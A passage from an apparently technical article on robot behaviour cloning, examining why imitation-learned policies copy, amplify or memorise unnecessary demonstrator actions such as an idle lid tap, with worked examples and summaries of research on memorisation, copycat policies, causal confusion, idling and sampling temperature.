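| Loss at the moment of choice | Training and held-out loss about equal, near the demonstrators' own unpredictability | Very low in training, high on held-out data | Often raised on both, but possibly normal if the excess appears only when the policy runs by itself |
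| More demonstrations from the same source | Rate settles at the demonstrators' rate | Quirk fades | Depends on the cause |
| Larger model, same data | Little change once the model can represent the habit | Quirk usually becomes stronger | Depends on the cause |

Amplification can have several causes, including overfitting, so the only sign that identifies it is that the policy performs an unnecessary action more often than the demonstrators did. A policy can also show different patterns for different actions, such as a tap shared by the demonstrators and a nudge it memorised. The engineer therefore has to test each unnecessary action separately.

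### Evidence that current policies memorise

Some current robot policies memorise their demonstrations. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, note that diffusion policies typically have more than 100 million parameters and learn from only 50 to 200 demonstrations. They propose that such a policy works like a lookup table, finding the training image most similar to what the cameras show and replaying the actions recorded with it.

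To test whether the copying is overfitting, researchers trained a diffusion policy to grasp a cup, using 30 demonstrations with the cup in a different place each time. They measured how closely the policy's actions followed the nearest recorded sequence, with a score of 1 for an exact replay and 0.5 for a movement halfway between the two nearest recordings. When the cup was between two training positions, the policy closely followed one of the neighbouring recordings. A policy that had learned a general rule for reaching would have produced a movement in between. Even when the researchers replaced one camera's view with a picture of a cat or a dog, the policy's output resembled a recorded sequence.

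The team also built an explicit lookup table that used a trained image encoder to find the closest recording. Like the diffusion policy, it grasped the cup in every trial at the training positions, but it used less than 1% as much memory. Replay was therefore enough for this task, but the task was small, with only one recording for each cup position, and He and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not hold for larger datasets.

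A simpler experiment in the same paper shows that a network can memorise or generalise depending on how much data it is trained on. The team trained a network with about 9.5 million parameters to generate points on the outline of a star. It reproduced the training points when given only 20, but learned the star's shape when given 100,000. A network with about 146 parameters didn't capture the shape with either amount of data.

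Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) found in *Beyond Validation Loss* that the length of training matters too. From 1,000 demonstrations of a simulated threading task, they used 200 to train one diffusion policy and a separate 200 to train another. They then gave both policies the same starting noise and the same images from the remaining 600 demonstrations. At first the policies' outputs became more alike, which should happen if both are learning the demonstrator's general behaviour. Later the outputs diverged, and each policy's actions became closer to its own training set than new expert actions were.

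Sun and colleagues saw memorisation and generalisation occur as separate phases of a single training run, so it is hard to classify a diffusion policy as doing only one or the other. Neither study counted unnecessary actions, so both are indirect evidence about overimitation. However, a policy that replays a recording will reproduce any tap in it, whether one person made the tap by accident or everyone made it out of habit.

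He and colleagues' similarity score suggests a way to test whether the policy in the box example is replaying recordings or has learned the general rate of tapping. The engineer could use the score to find runs in new scenes where the policy's movements follow one of the 20% of recordings without a tap, then repeat those runs with different starting noise. The first runs can't separate the two explanations, because they were selected for matching recordings without a tap. In the repeats, a replaying policy would mostly return to the same recording and skip the tap, while a policy that had learned the general rate would tap about 80% of the time.

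### Why held-out loss is a poor guide to success

Park and Levine found that held-out loss can be a poor guide to success. One reason, from the population argument, is that a policy lowers its held-out loss by copying useless habits more accurately. Cowling's experiment shows how large the discrepancy between held-out loss and success can be.

Cowling trained four kinds of policy on between 12 and 200 demonstrations and compared their held-out errors with their success in 930 runs on the real arm. For each kind of policy, lower error went with higher success, but no more strongly than the number of demonstrations alone would predict. Among policies trained on the same demonstrations, error didn't predict which would succeed more often. At 200 demonstrations, ranking the kinds of policy by error gave nearly the reverse of their ranking by success. The diffusion policies trained on recordings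 that included the idle stretch had the lowest held-out error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 runs.

In most of those failures, the arm never moved. Testing on held-out demonstrations could not reveal this, because every demonstrator eventually moved. The idle frames at the start of each recording made the problem worse, since a policy that stays still predicts those frames correctly. When Cowling removed the idle stretches and retrained, held-out error looked slightly worse, but success rose from 5% to 49%.

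Part of the reversed ranking comes from how Cowling measured error. The diffusion policies' score covered 24 future steps, while another policy's covered 100, and distant steps are harder to predict. SmolVLA and π0.5 were scored over the same number of steps, so comparing them is fairer. At 200 demonstrations their errors were almost equal, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of runs and π0.5 in 73%. Among runs in which the arm started moving, the rates were 71% and 73%, so almost the whole gap came from runs in which SmolVLA never started. These results come from one task on one arm, tested in dimmer light than the demonstrations were recorded in, and the exact figures may not carry over to other robots.

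Diffusion policies have an additional problem, because their loss doesn't directly measure error in the actions they output. In training, noise of varying strength is added to a recorded action sequence, and the loss measures how well the network identifies that noise. In Cowling's experiment, the diffusion policies' held-out loss rose several-fold during training, while the error in the actions they output fell by up to 29%. Cowling's explanation is that a network that has memorised its training sequences pulls every noisy sequence towards one of them. That pull is often wrong for an unseen recording at a given noise level, but the full denoising process can still end at a suitable action.

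Measurements by Sun and colleagues, whose policies also had rising held-out losses late in training, suggest that this is compatible with their evidence of overfitting. As training continued, a typical sampled action moved closer to the expert's, while the best of many samples moved further away. In simulation, average success kept improving or levelled off, but the policies became less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts from the same start. On a real robot that pushed a T-shaped block, a policy from epoch 46 beat the one from epoch 200 by 10% on single attempts and by 20% when one success in five attempts was enough. Longer training therefore doesn't always help, even for policies that benefit from some memorisation.

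For a diffusion policy, it is better to measure the tapping decision directly. An engineer can take the frame just before the choice in each held-out recording, sample 100 action sequences from the policy and count how many begin a tap. The resulting share estimates the policy's probability of tapping in that scene, which the engineer can use to calculate the loss in nats. Robot runs are still necessary because recorded frames don't include the situations the policy creates by its own mistakes.

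### Planting useless actions

The cleanest way to separate habits from quirks is to add known useless actions to the demonstrations. The detour experiment in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* comes closest to this, but it can't distinguish a learned habit from replayed recordings, and it used only one policy model. No published experiment appears to have added useless actions, varied model capacity, and counted how often the policies copied those actions, so the evidence on capacity is indirect.

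A simulated version of the box task could fill the gap. A scripted demonstrator would open the box, and the script would control three extra gestures:

- It taps the lid in 20%, 50% or 80% of recordings, chosen at random so that the tap has no connection with anything in the scene.
- It touches the left side of the box in a random 2% of recordings. Every recording has a differently patterned sticker on the table, so a model could link each touch to its sticker.
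- It never touches the right side of the box. Any right-side touches by the policy give a baseline for movements that it produces without copying them, like the zoo visitors who fiddled with the puzzle box before seeing anyone open it.

Before training, the experimenter would apply the deletion test to each gesture, without counting time among the aims. The experimenter would then train models of five sizes on 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 recordings, with three random seeds for each combination. Doing this for all three tapping rates would produce 180 policies. Running each policy 200 times would take 36,000 runs, compared with 1,340 in Cowling's whole project. That many runs is feasible in simulation but not on most real robots.

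If policies copy shared habits accurately, their tapping rates should be close to 20%, 50% and 80% for every model large enough to do the task. Rates consistently above those values would mean the policies amplify the habits. To measure memorisation, the experimenter would reuse the stickers that accompanied left-side touches, with the box in new positions. The script would still touch the side in only 2% of these scenes. A policy that touched it much more often would have overfitted, and the excess should grow with model size and shrink with more recordings.

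The most informative result would be how the tapping rate changes with capacity. If larger models touched the side more often than smaller ones but tapped no more often, capacity would affect the copying of quirks but not habits. If larger models also tapped more at the same planted rate, and the excess disappeared with more data, overfitting would partly explain overimitated habits too. The experimenter would need to report task success along with both rates, because a small model that fails to reach the box can't tap it.

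### The looser meaning of overfitting

Many people call a policy overfitted if it has learned anything irrelevant to the goal, even a habit that all its demonstrators share. This usage makes sense if demonstrations are noisy evidence of what a person meant to do. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) treats them this way, and considers actions the person could have intended but did not show. If the demonstrators meant only to open the box, a policy that learns the tap has fitted noise. *Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking* (2025) similarly attributes inefficient policies to the standard practice of treating every demonstration as an ideal to reproduce.

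Textbook noise averages out as data accumulate, but a tap that appears in 80% of recordings does not. Engineers who call the tap overfitting may therefore spend money on more recordings of the same people and get a more precise copy of the habit. Methods that concentrate on the most common behaviour don't help either. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* notes that they fall short when most of the data isn't expert behaviour. For the box, they would raise the tapping rate from 80% towards 100%.

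However, the looser meaning does cover a failure that the statistical test can miss. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) warns that a policy that relies on task-irrelevant information may not respond properly when its surroundings change. Suppose the operators in one lab tap only red boxes, because the red ones once had a sticky lid. Held-out recordings from that lab will show the same pattern, so the policy hasn't overfitted by the statistical definition, but it will predict badly in a lab without that custom. An engineer who plans to use the robot elsewhere should hold out recordings from other labs as well as other people, although even these won't reveal that a tap is unnecessary if it is customary everywhere.

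## Why a policy may copy more than its demonstrators did

A robot might press its finger on the lid and never lift it, even though every demonstrator lifted theirs after half a second. Neither an accurately learned habit nor a memorised recording explains this. Failures of this kind can occur even with plenty of data and a low held-out loss. Some arise because the policy's earlier actions influence its next one, and others because the policy and the demonstrators have different information.

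### Repeating the last action

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) explain what they call the copycat problem with the example of a recording of a car that waits at a red light and drives off when it turns green.

Suppose the recording has 600 frames, with the driver braking at a red light in the first half and accelerating after it turns green in the second. The driver's action changes only once, so a policy that always repeats the driver's previous action makes only one mistake. It can infer that action from two successive images, which show whether the car was moving. The policy does just as well on held-out recordings. When it drives the car itself, however, the previous action is its own, so once it is braking, it keeps braking even after the light turns green.

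A policy that stays stopped after the light turns green is prolonging a wait that is no longer necessary. A robot arm can do the same with a pause. If the demonstrators held still for two seconds before lifting the lid, a policy can predict the action in nearly every frame of the pause by repeating the last one, and a policy that has learned to do so may never lift the lid.

To look for this kind of copying, the team cloned expert controllers on six simulated tasks, most of which involved moving a body forward, such as a humanoid or a one-legged hopper. The clones received joint positions from two consecutive moments but no velocities. The team then trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine actions alone, once on the expert's runs and once on the clone's. On all six tasks, the prediction errors were between 3 and 38 times smaller for the clone than for the expert.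 The clone also tended to score worse relative to the expert on tasks where this gap was larger. Some clones never moved from their starting position.

In these measurements, policies exaggerate a feature of their demonstrations, which memorising individual recordings would not obviously cause. The evidence about overimitation is still indirect, because efficient, smooth movements are also predictable.

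The team's remedy removes information about the previous action from what the policy uses. One network compresses the observations into a summary, and a second predicts the next action from it. A third network, the adversary, learns to recover the previous action from the summary, while the first learns to prevent this. Removing everything about the previous action would also remove information needed to predict the next one, because the two are the same during a wait. The adversary therefore also receives the correct next action, so removing information that the two actions share from the summary doesn't make the adversary's task harder.

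This raised the average score on all six tasks. On the hopper task, it rose from 293 to 1,086, compared with the expert's 1,780. On the humanoid task, it rose only from 565 to 671, compared with the expert's 4,963. A version with only the adversary more than doubled the ordinary clone's score on the hopper task, even though its held-out error was over ten times the clone's.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, explain when copying the last action gives a lower loss than driving well. Let ε be the share of frames in which the demonstrator's action changes, and suppose that the copying policy has a squared error of 1 in those frames and 0 in all others. Its average error is then ε. A policy that responds properly to the traffic light will still be slightly wrong in most frames, because of noise in the demonstrations or limits of the model. If its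 average error is m, copying has the lower loss whenever

m > ε

For example, if the action changes in 1% of frames, ε is 0.01. A policy that brakes and accelerates at the right times but is off by 0.15 in every frame has an average squared error of 0.0225, more than twice that of the copying policy, which ignores the light. The paper acknowledges that this argument isn't fully rigorous, since a third policy might drive well and also have a lower error than the copying policy.

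More recordings of the same kind don't change ε, so they help only if they reduce m. A smaller model is likely to increase m, which favors copying. Recordings with more stops and starts would increase ε and should help.

The 2021 remedy has a similar effect without new recordings. It trains a small network to predict each action from past actions alone, finds the frames where that network is most wrong, and gives those frames more weight in the cloning loss. In a driving simulator with dense traffic, ordinary cloning with a history of images completed 33% of test drives. Reweighting raised this to 43%, which only matched a policy that received a single image and the car's speed. When the speed was withheld, so that a policy had to infer it from the history, the single-image policy completed 9% of drives, ordinary cloning with history 26%, and the reweighted version 37%.

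In the version without speed, the reweighted policy also had a lower ordinary loss, even on the training data, than the policy trained to minimise that loss. The latter policy learned to copy because copying was easy to learn, even though it was not the best available fit to the demonstrations.

When the reweighting was too extreme, the policy sometimes couldn't keep to its lane. The method could also give high weight to recording errors. It wouldn't remove a tap on the lid, because the tap begins with a change of action, and reweighting would make the policy learn the start of the tap more carefully.

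A method called DAgger addresses the problem more directly. The policy runs, an expert labels the situations it reaches with the correct action, and the labelled situations are added to the training data. A car stuck at a green light then supplies many examples in which the last action was braking and the correct one is accelerating. In the 2020 experiments, DAgger with 1,000 expert queries beat the adversarial method on five tasks, though narrowly on three. On the humanoid task, it was only slightly ahead after 100,000 queries. In the driving simulator, even 120,000 queries raised success only from 33% to 35%. If the expert taps lids unnecessarily, the labels will include the tap, so the policy will still be trained to copy it.

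### Extra information that misleads the policy

Other inputs besides the previous action can mislead a policy. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. If the camera sees the dashboard, a policy can predict braking from the light and ignore the pedestrian in the road. That policy won't start braking when it drives, because the light stays off until the brake is pressed. A policy trained on the same images with the dashboard covered drives well, even though it has less information.

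The same confusion could turn a brief tap into an endless one. Suppose a light on the robot's wrist comes on when its finger touches the lid, and the demonstrators press for four more frames before lifting. While the light is on, the next action is "press" in four cases out of five. A policy that relies on the light and always takes the likeliest action will never lift its finger. A policy that samples from these probabilities will press for four more frames on average, as the demonstrators did, but about one tap in ten will last at least ten more. Whether a policy amplifies a habit can therefore depend on how an engineer turns its predicted probabilities into actions.

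De Haan and colleagues tested the effect of extra information on two control tasks and three Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, with and without the previous action added to the input as a number or a symbol on the screen. The policies that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to reach the same score or never reached it. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action had a lower held-out loss but also a lower score.

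To find the misleading inputs, the method trains a single network with a random subset of its inputs hidden at each step, and with a signal marking which ones are hidden. The trained network provides a different policy for each subset. The method runs some of these policies, records the total score of each run, and estimates how much each input helped or hurt. Thirty inputs have about a billion subsets, but the method doesn't need to try them all because it scores each input separately. On the two control tasks, it found the true causes of the expert's actions within tens of runs.

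In an alternative version, an expert supplied the correct action in situations where the candidate policies disagreed. This worked on the control tasks but not on the Atari games. Both versions need inputs that separate the true causes from the misleading ones, and raw camera images do not separate them. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) propose a method that requires only the ability to choose each run's starting state, without scores or an expert. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the method never hides an input that influences the expert, but they demonstrate it only on two simple control problems.

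More demonstrations therefore don't reliably fix causal confusion, and a smaller network can still learn to base its actions on a light. Running the policy helps because it breaks the link between the light and the demonstrator's decision. But hiding inputs can only correct actions that depend on those inputs. If the demonstrators tap 80% of lids regardless of the scene, no subset of inputs will make the policy stop tapping.

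### Using the past too little

Newer policies may have the opposite problem. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the predictability test on three simulated manipulation tasks, this time predicting each action from the one before it. Policies trained by regression, which output a single best guess, were again more predictable than their demonstrators. Diffusion policies were much less predictable. Their actions depended on previous actions 10 to 100 times more weakly than the demonstrators' did, even though the policies received the last 16 observations.

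A low score on this test could partly reflect random variation in the actions a diffusion policy samples. But the policies improved when Torne and colleagues made them use their history, by training them to output their past actions along with the future ones. This forces the policies to retain information about what they did. The predictability of their actions moved close to the demonstrators'. On two long simulated tasks that require memory, success rose from below 30% to nearly 100%. On four real tasks, it averaged 70%, compared with 15% for policies without a history.

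Forgetting can also produce unnecessary actions. A policy that doesn't use its history can't detect that it has already tapped the lid, so it may tap again. One of the real tasks required the robot to transfer exactly two scoops, and policies without a history often transferred the wrong number. The study doesn't report how many extra scoops they made, so it doesn't show how often forgetting leads to repetition.

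The adversarial method removes information about past actions, while past-token prediction preserves it, so using the one meant for the other problem could make a policy worse. Before choosing, an engineer should compare how predictable the policy's actions are with how predictable the demonstrators' are. If the policy taps repeatedly and its actions are less predictable than theirs, it probably needs to use its history better. More demonstrations or a smaller model wouldn't obviously help with that. DAgger might, because it would add situations in which the lid has already been tapped, but only if the policy can tell them apart from situations in which it hasn't.

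### Stalling before difficult movements

Demonstrators often slow down before a delicate movement, such as pushing a plug into a socket. They hold the plug almost still while they line it up, so the recorded actions there are tiny. When a policy reaches the same place, it predicts a tiny movement, which leaves the next image almost identical, so it predicts the same movement again. The demonstrator moved on after judging that the plug was aligned, but the policy may have no input that reflects this judgment, and it can stay there until time runs out.

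Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, measured how often this happens, defining idling as a sustained period in which the robot's joints hardly move. Across nine simulated two-armed tasks, with between 214 and 616 human demonstrations each, the main policy idled in 84.9% of its failed runs. On a real-world task in which a three-fingered hand had to insert a connector, the figure was 90%. Diffusion policies idled in a smaller but still substantial share of their failures.

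These percentages don't prove that idling caused the failures. The simulated runs could last 50 seconds, and a robot that had dropped its object early might have stopped afterwards.

When the main policy idled, it was consistently predicting the same small, ineffective movement rather than switching rapidly between conflicting actions that canceled out. Actions sampled from the policy had a variance of 0.00038 in idle states, about one-sixth of the 0.0023 measured elsewhere.

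The main policy's loss may contribute to this. Minimising it is equivalent to minimising absolute error, and the single prediction that does this is the median. If more than half of the recorded actions near the socket are close to zero, the median is close to zero too, even though every demonstrator eventually pushed the plug in. Chen and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

To suppress idling, the team removed small actions from the training data and made the policy execute 40 steps at a time without using new images. The share of failures with idling fell to 3.5%, but overall success often fell too, even after extensive tuning, probably because many of the small actions were needed for precise work. Cowling's policies improved greatly when trained without the idle stretches in their recordings, but those stretches came before the operator had started the task.

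Chen and colleagues instead nudged the arm back towards its starting position whenever it idled, without changing the data. This raised the success rate by an average of 4.4 percentage points on the simulated tasks. On the real connector task, the gain was between 15 and 35 points, or three to seven extra successes in 20 trials. The small gain in simulation suggests that many of the idle runs had problems that a nudge couldn't fix.

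Copying can't explain all the idling, because the training data for the connector task contained no pauses. The data came from a million runs of a program that had learned the task in simulation. The policy idled on the real robot, where the images differed from the simulated ones and some small differences in position were hard to see. An engineer who sees a robot pause should check whether the demonstrators paused in the same place before blaming the demonstrations.

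If the policy stalls because it has few examples of what comes next, more data should help, but the connector task shows that even a million runs may not be enough if they come from different conditions. The experiments didn't vary model size, so they don't show that a smaller model would stall less. Training on the policy's own runs can help if it distinguishes good runs from bad ones. After the simulated policies had learned from their successes in 5,000 attempts, imitating the successes in another 250 made almost no difference. They kept improving when the new attempts included nudges and the training lowered the probability of actions that had led to idling in failed runs.

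### When the policy knows more than its demonstrators

A policy can also perform more unnecessary actions than its demonstrators even if it copies every action at exactly the demonstrated rate, as the AI researcher Leo Gao explains in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*. Suppose people use a calculator while demonstrating a task that involves arithmetic. Using it takes a little time, but this is worthwhile for them because they are poor at mental arithmetic. A model that is better at mental arithmetic could skip the calculator, but cloning trains it to use one as often as they did.

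The same thing can happen with the box. Suppose the operators' camera doesn't show the latch, so before every lift they move the arm aside to check whether the latch is open. The robot has a second camera that always shows the latch, so a policy with access to both cameras could lift the lid straight away. But the operators never did that, so the policy learns to move the arm aside first, even though it can already see the latch. Its copying rate is 100%, the same as theirs, so counting actions would reveal no amplification, even though the check was necessary only for the operators. To detect the problem, the engineer has to apply the deletion test to the policy.

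None of the usual remedies for overfitting would help here. More demonstrations would contain more looks. A smaller model might need the calculator, but only because it would be worse at arithmetic. Even DAgger would fail if the expert labelled the policy's runs using only the operators' camera, because the expert would still want to check the latch. Gao argues that training with a reward would correct the error, since a policy would receive less reward if it wasted effort getting information it already had. This requires a reward that penalizes the effort of looking.

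Gao's post gives an argument about this case but no experiment. The argument follows closely from the cloning loss, which has no term for information the policy already has. A simple test would be to train two policies on the same demonstrations, one with the second camera and one without, and compare how often each looks.

### When the policy knows less than its demonstrators

According to Gao, the reverse mismatch is more dangerous because a model that has less information than its demonstrators will act as confidently as they did without requesting what it lacks. This mismatch can also lead a policy to treat its own actions as evidence about the world. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this a delusion in *Shaking the foundations* and illustrate it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog.

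In the demonstrations, an expert knows which of two boxes holds a prize and always opens that one. A sequence model learns from recordings of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. Both boxes held the prize equally often, so the model opens each with a probability of 50%. If it opens box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty, because in the recordings a prize always followed that action. The correct probability is still 50%, because the model chose at random.

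The error comes from how the model updates its estimate of the hidden fact θ, here the location of the prize, after an action a and an observation o. A model of the expert uses

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

The middle factor, P(a | θ), treats the action as evidence of what the expert knew. This is correct if the expert chose the action, but if the model chose it without knowing θ, the action is not evidence about θ and the factor should be left out. Ortega and colleagues describe this as treating the action as an intervention.

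The mistake can make a policy repeat a useless action. In another of their examples, a player chooses among five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and chooses it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model of this expert tries arm 3 and wins nothing. It should become less confident that arm 3 is the best, because the best arm fails only a third as often as the others. But the model treats its own choice as the expert's, and the expert would have chosen arm 3 six times as often if it were the best. Multiplying 6 by 1/3 gives 2, so the failed attempt doubles the model's odds that arm 3 is the best arm, relative to any one of the others.

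Arm 1 was the best, but in one of three sample runs the model chose arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times. Another run settled on a different wrong arm. Without the mistaken factor in the model, all three runs came to favour arm 1.

To see how this could affect the box robot, suppose that one lid in five sticks. The operators hear over a headset which lids are stuck, and they tap each of those four times to loosen it. The recordings contain no sound, so a policy trained on them can't tell which lids stick and starts tapping about one in five at random. After the first tap, its history looks like the start of a recording with a sticking lid, so it taps three more times. Its overall tapping rate matches the operators', but most of its taps are useless because the lids weren't stuck.

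Ortega and colleagues conclude that neither a more expressive model nor more data removes the bias. A smaller model doesn't remove the cause either. Cutting off the policy's history would stop it from using its earlier actions as clues, but the policy would then forget what it had already tried. The simplest solution is to give the policy the missing information, in this case the messages from the headset. The problem also shrinks if the camera images reveal which lids stick.

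If the information isn't available when the robot runs, feedback on the policy's own actions can help. An expert who knows which lids stick watches the policy tap a free one and labels the next action as "lift". The policy then learns that its own tap doesn't indicate a sticking lid. This resembles DAgger, but here the feedback is needed even if the policy predicts the expert perfectly. Ortega and colleagues consider the general problem unsolved when only recordings are available.

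Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, tested a version of retraining that needs no expert. They first trained a small transformer on games in which experts opened a padlock by flipping 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game. The correct setting of the other five varied, and only the experts knew it. The model therefore had to guess these five, but it predicted success as if it had known them. Further training on the model's own attempts, with the failures labelled as failures, reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predictions of success and the truth from 1.39 to 0.18. Retraining barely improved the model's actions, however, as the share of games in which it found the correct setting rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

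Douglas and colleagues also describe how a model can become too cautious when it learns from unskilled players. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. Random players who start with a diamond win only a quarter of their games, because they usually choose a heart later. As a result, two-thirds of the winners started with a heart. A model trained on these games and asked to play like a winner will also start with a heart two-thirds of the time, although it would choose diamonds in the remaining rounds if it started with one.

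A robot could keep a needless precaution for the same reason. If clumsy operators succeed more often when they steady the box first, a policy asked to imitate successful runs may steady it too, even if its own grip never slips. More recordings of clumsy operators or a smaller model would not help, because steadying the box would still be associated with success in the data. Retraining on the policy's own successful runs helps, because those runs reflect what happens when the policy itself skips the precaution. In the card game, each round of retraining doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, so the probability rises from 33% to 50%, then 67%, then 80%. Retraining works only if the policy sometimes tries the better option, so it cannot help a policy that steadies the box every time.

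## Limiting the model's expressivity

If a policy taps lids because it has overfitted its demonstrations, simplifying the policy might reduce the tapping. Engineers can simplify it by using fewer parameters, discouraging a large network from using all its capacity, showing the policy less history, making it choose one action instead of sampling from a distribution, or training it to prefer simple behaviour. These methods have different effects on the tapping.

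### Smaller networks and lighter training

A smaller network can't represent the most complicated policies, which aren't necessarily the ones with useless actions. Tapping the lid of a box is useless but takes only one crude movement, while lifting the lid requires precise control of the fingers. Nudging the box whenever a blue mug is in view is also useless, but it requires the network to recognise the mug. As the network shrinks, it may well lose the nudge first, but it could lose the lift before the tap.

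Regularisation keeps the network's size but penalises some policies during training. Weight decay, a common form, pulls the network's weights towards zero, which discourages the policy from learning a strong rule from a single recording with a mug. It can also pull the policy's probabilities towards 50%, so a regularised policy can perform a rare habit more often than its demonstrators did. The log-odds of an event with probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). If regularisation halves the log-odds, the probability of tapping a lid falls from 80% to 67%, while the probability of a habit that only 20% of demonstrators have rises to 33%.

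Early stopping ends training before the network fits its sample closely. Stopping when Sun and colleagues' two policies began to diverge should keep a policy from learning much of what is peculiar to one sample, but not from learning a habit common to both samples, such as the tap. It may also lower the success rate, since Park and Levine's policies kept improving long after their validation loss started to rise.

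### A shorter history

A policy that receives only the current image can still start a tap, because it can see the closed box, but it can't represent "tap once". Suppose the arm returns to exactly the same position after a tap, so that the image is the same as before. In 100 recordings with 80 taps, this image appears 180 times, 100 times before any tap and 80 times after one. The demonstrators tap in 80 of these cases and lift in the other 100, so a policy that matches them taps with probability 80/180, or 44%, every time it sees the image.

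This policy averages 0.8 taps per run, the same as the demonstrators. But it taps at least once in only 44% of runs, compared with their 80%, and at least twice in 20% of runs, though no demonstrator tapped more than once in a run. The shorter history therefore appears to nearly halve the copying rate if we count runs with a tap, but to leave it unchanged if we count taps.

If the policy also always chooses the most likely action, it lifts every time and never taps. It gets this right by luck, because it has learned nothing about what the box needs. In a task that requires exactly two scoops, each recording would contain three moments that look the same to a policy that can't see how many scoops it has made. The demonstrators scoop at two of them, so scooping is the most likely action and the policy would never stop.

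*ACT-JEPA* (2025) notes that policies that predict one action at a time also struggle when demonstrators pause to think, because the right action then depends on more than the current observation. It instead predicts a sequence of actions at once, so part of a pause can fit inside a single prediction. A shorter history removes the shortcut of repeating the last action only if the images don't reveal that action.

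### Choosing the likeliest action

Many policies output probabilities, and an engineer decides how to turn them into actions. A common setting is the temperature, T. If the policy has learned to tap with probability p, sampling at temperature T makes it tap with probability

q = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

At a temperature of 1, q equals p. At 0.5, the formula squares both probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. For p = 80%, the squares are 0.64 and 0.04, so q is 0.64/0.68, or 94%. As the temperature approaches zero, the policy becomes deterministic and always takes the most likely action.

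| Demonstrators who tap | Policy at temperature 1 | Policy at temperature 0.5 | Likeliest action only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.3% | Never taps |
| 20% | 20% | 6% | Never taps |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | Tie |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | Always taps |
| 95% | 95% | 99.7% | Always taps |

Lowering the temperature therefore removes minority habits and strengthens majority ones. It amplifies the 80% tap even in a policy that hasn't overfitted.

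The effect is larger when a policy makes the same decision repeatedly. In the earlier wrist-light example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 lengthens the remaining part of the press from an average of 4 frames to 16.

Rare actions can also be necessary. Suppose some latches stick, and only wiggling frees them. After a failed lift, demonstrators lift again 70% of the time and wiggle the latch 30% of the time, however many lifts have already failed. A policy that copies these rates lifts 3.3 times on average before it wiggles the latch. At a temperature of 0.5 it lifts 6.4 times, and a deterministic policy keeps lifting until time runs out.

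Whether a policy copies a habit also depends on how consistently people perform it. Suppose 60% of demonstrators tap the lid, split equally between the left, middle and right, and the other 40% lift it straight away. Lifting is then the most common single action, so a policy that picks the most likely action never taps, even though most demonstrators did. If everyone who tapped had chosen the same spot, the policy would always tap.

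Low temperatures work well when demonstrators make different mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on chess transcripts and found that it could sometimes play better than every player in its data. They proved that low-temperature sampling can make this possible. If weak players blunder in different ways but often find the same good move, choosing the most common move filters out the blunders. It doesn't filter out a habit that most demonstrators share.

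None of these calculations applies to a deterministic policy trained by regression, the usual method for such policies according to *Physical AI*. With squared error, the policy averages the demonstrated movements instead of choosing the most common one.

### Looking for a simple explanation

In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Shahabedin Sagheb and Dylan Losey present Counter-BC, a method designed for people who know what they want to show a robot but show it clumsily. Sagheb and Losey assume that each recorded action is the ideal action plus an error. Counter-BC treats every action within a distance Δ of the recorded one as something the person might have meant and lets the policy choose among them.

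For each recorded action, the loss comes to

loss = H − log Z

where Z is the total probability that the policy gives to the allowed actions. H is the entropy of the policy's choice among them, which measures how spread out that choice is. The loss is lowest when the policy confidently picks a single allowed action, whether or not it is the recorded one.

When Δ is zero, only the recorded action is allowed and the formula reduces to ordinary cloning. When Δ is unlimited, every action is allowed, so any policy that always makes a definite choice has the lowest possible loss, regardless of the demonstrations. At values in between, the policy can adjust the recorded actions so that similar situations lead to similar actions. A policy that does this is "simple" in the sense used here, even if its network is no smaller.

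Sagheb and Losey collected demonstrations from 20 people on three simulated tasks. For a fourth, they used existing demonstrations from six operators of mixed skill. Counter-BC improved on ordinary cloning by 10% in driving across an intersection, 39% in balancing a pole and 21% in moving a can. It improved by 2,370% in a car-racing game, probably more because the ordinary clone drove badly than because Counter-BC drove well.

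The team also tested simulated demonstrators with errors of controlled size. All the methods did about equally well without errors, and Counter-BC's advantage generally grew with larger errors. The advantage was less consistent when demonstrators acted optimally most of the time and erratically otherwise. In that case, a rival method that concentrates on the most common action sometimes did better, which is consistent with the temperature calculation.

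The same 20 people then played air hockey by controlling a real robot arm with a joystick, sometimes missing the puck or hitting it off-centre. Each policy was trained on 10 to 160 seconds of this data. Across 50 rounds of training and testing per method, Counter-BC hit the puck more often than the three alternatives and took less time per hit.

Its arm also travelled a shorter distance per hit than the ordinary clone's. This is the closest the study comes to measuring unnecessary motion, but distance per hit also improves when the robot hits the puck more often, even if it wastes as much motion as before. One alternative did about as well on this measure because its arm stayed near its starting position, where it often missed the puck.

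Counter-BC would probably not remove the tap. Sagheb and Losey scale actions to a unit sphere and usually set Δ to 0.4. On that scale, moving down to tap and moving up to lift, both at full speed, are 2 apart. The two sets of allowed actions don't overlap, so Counter-BC can't treat a recorded tap as a lift. If 80% of recordings contain a tap at that point, the loss is lowest for a policy that taps 80% of the time, as in ordinary cloning.

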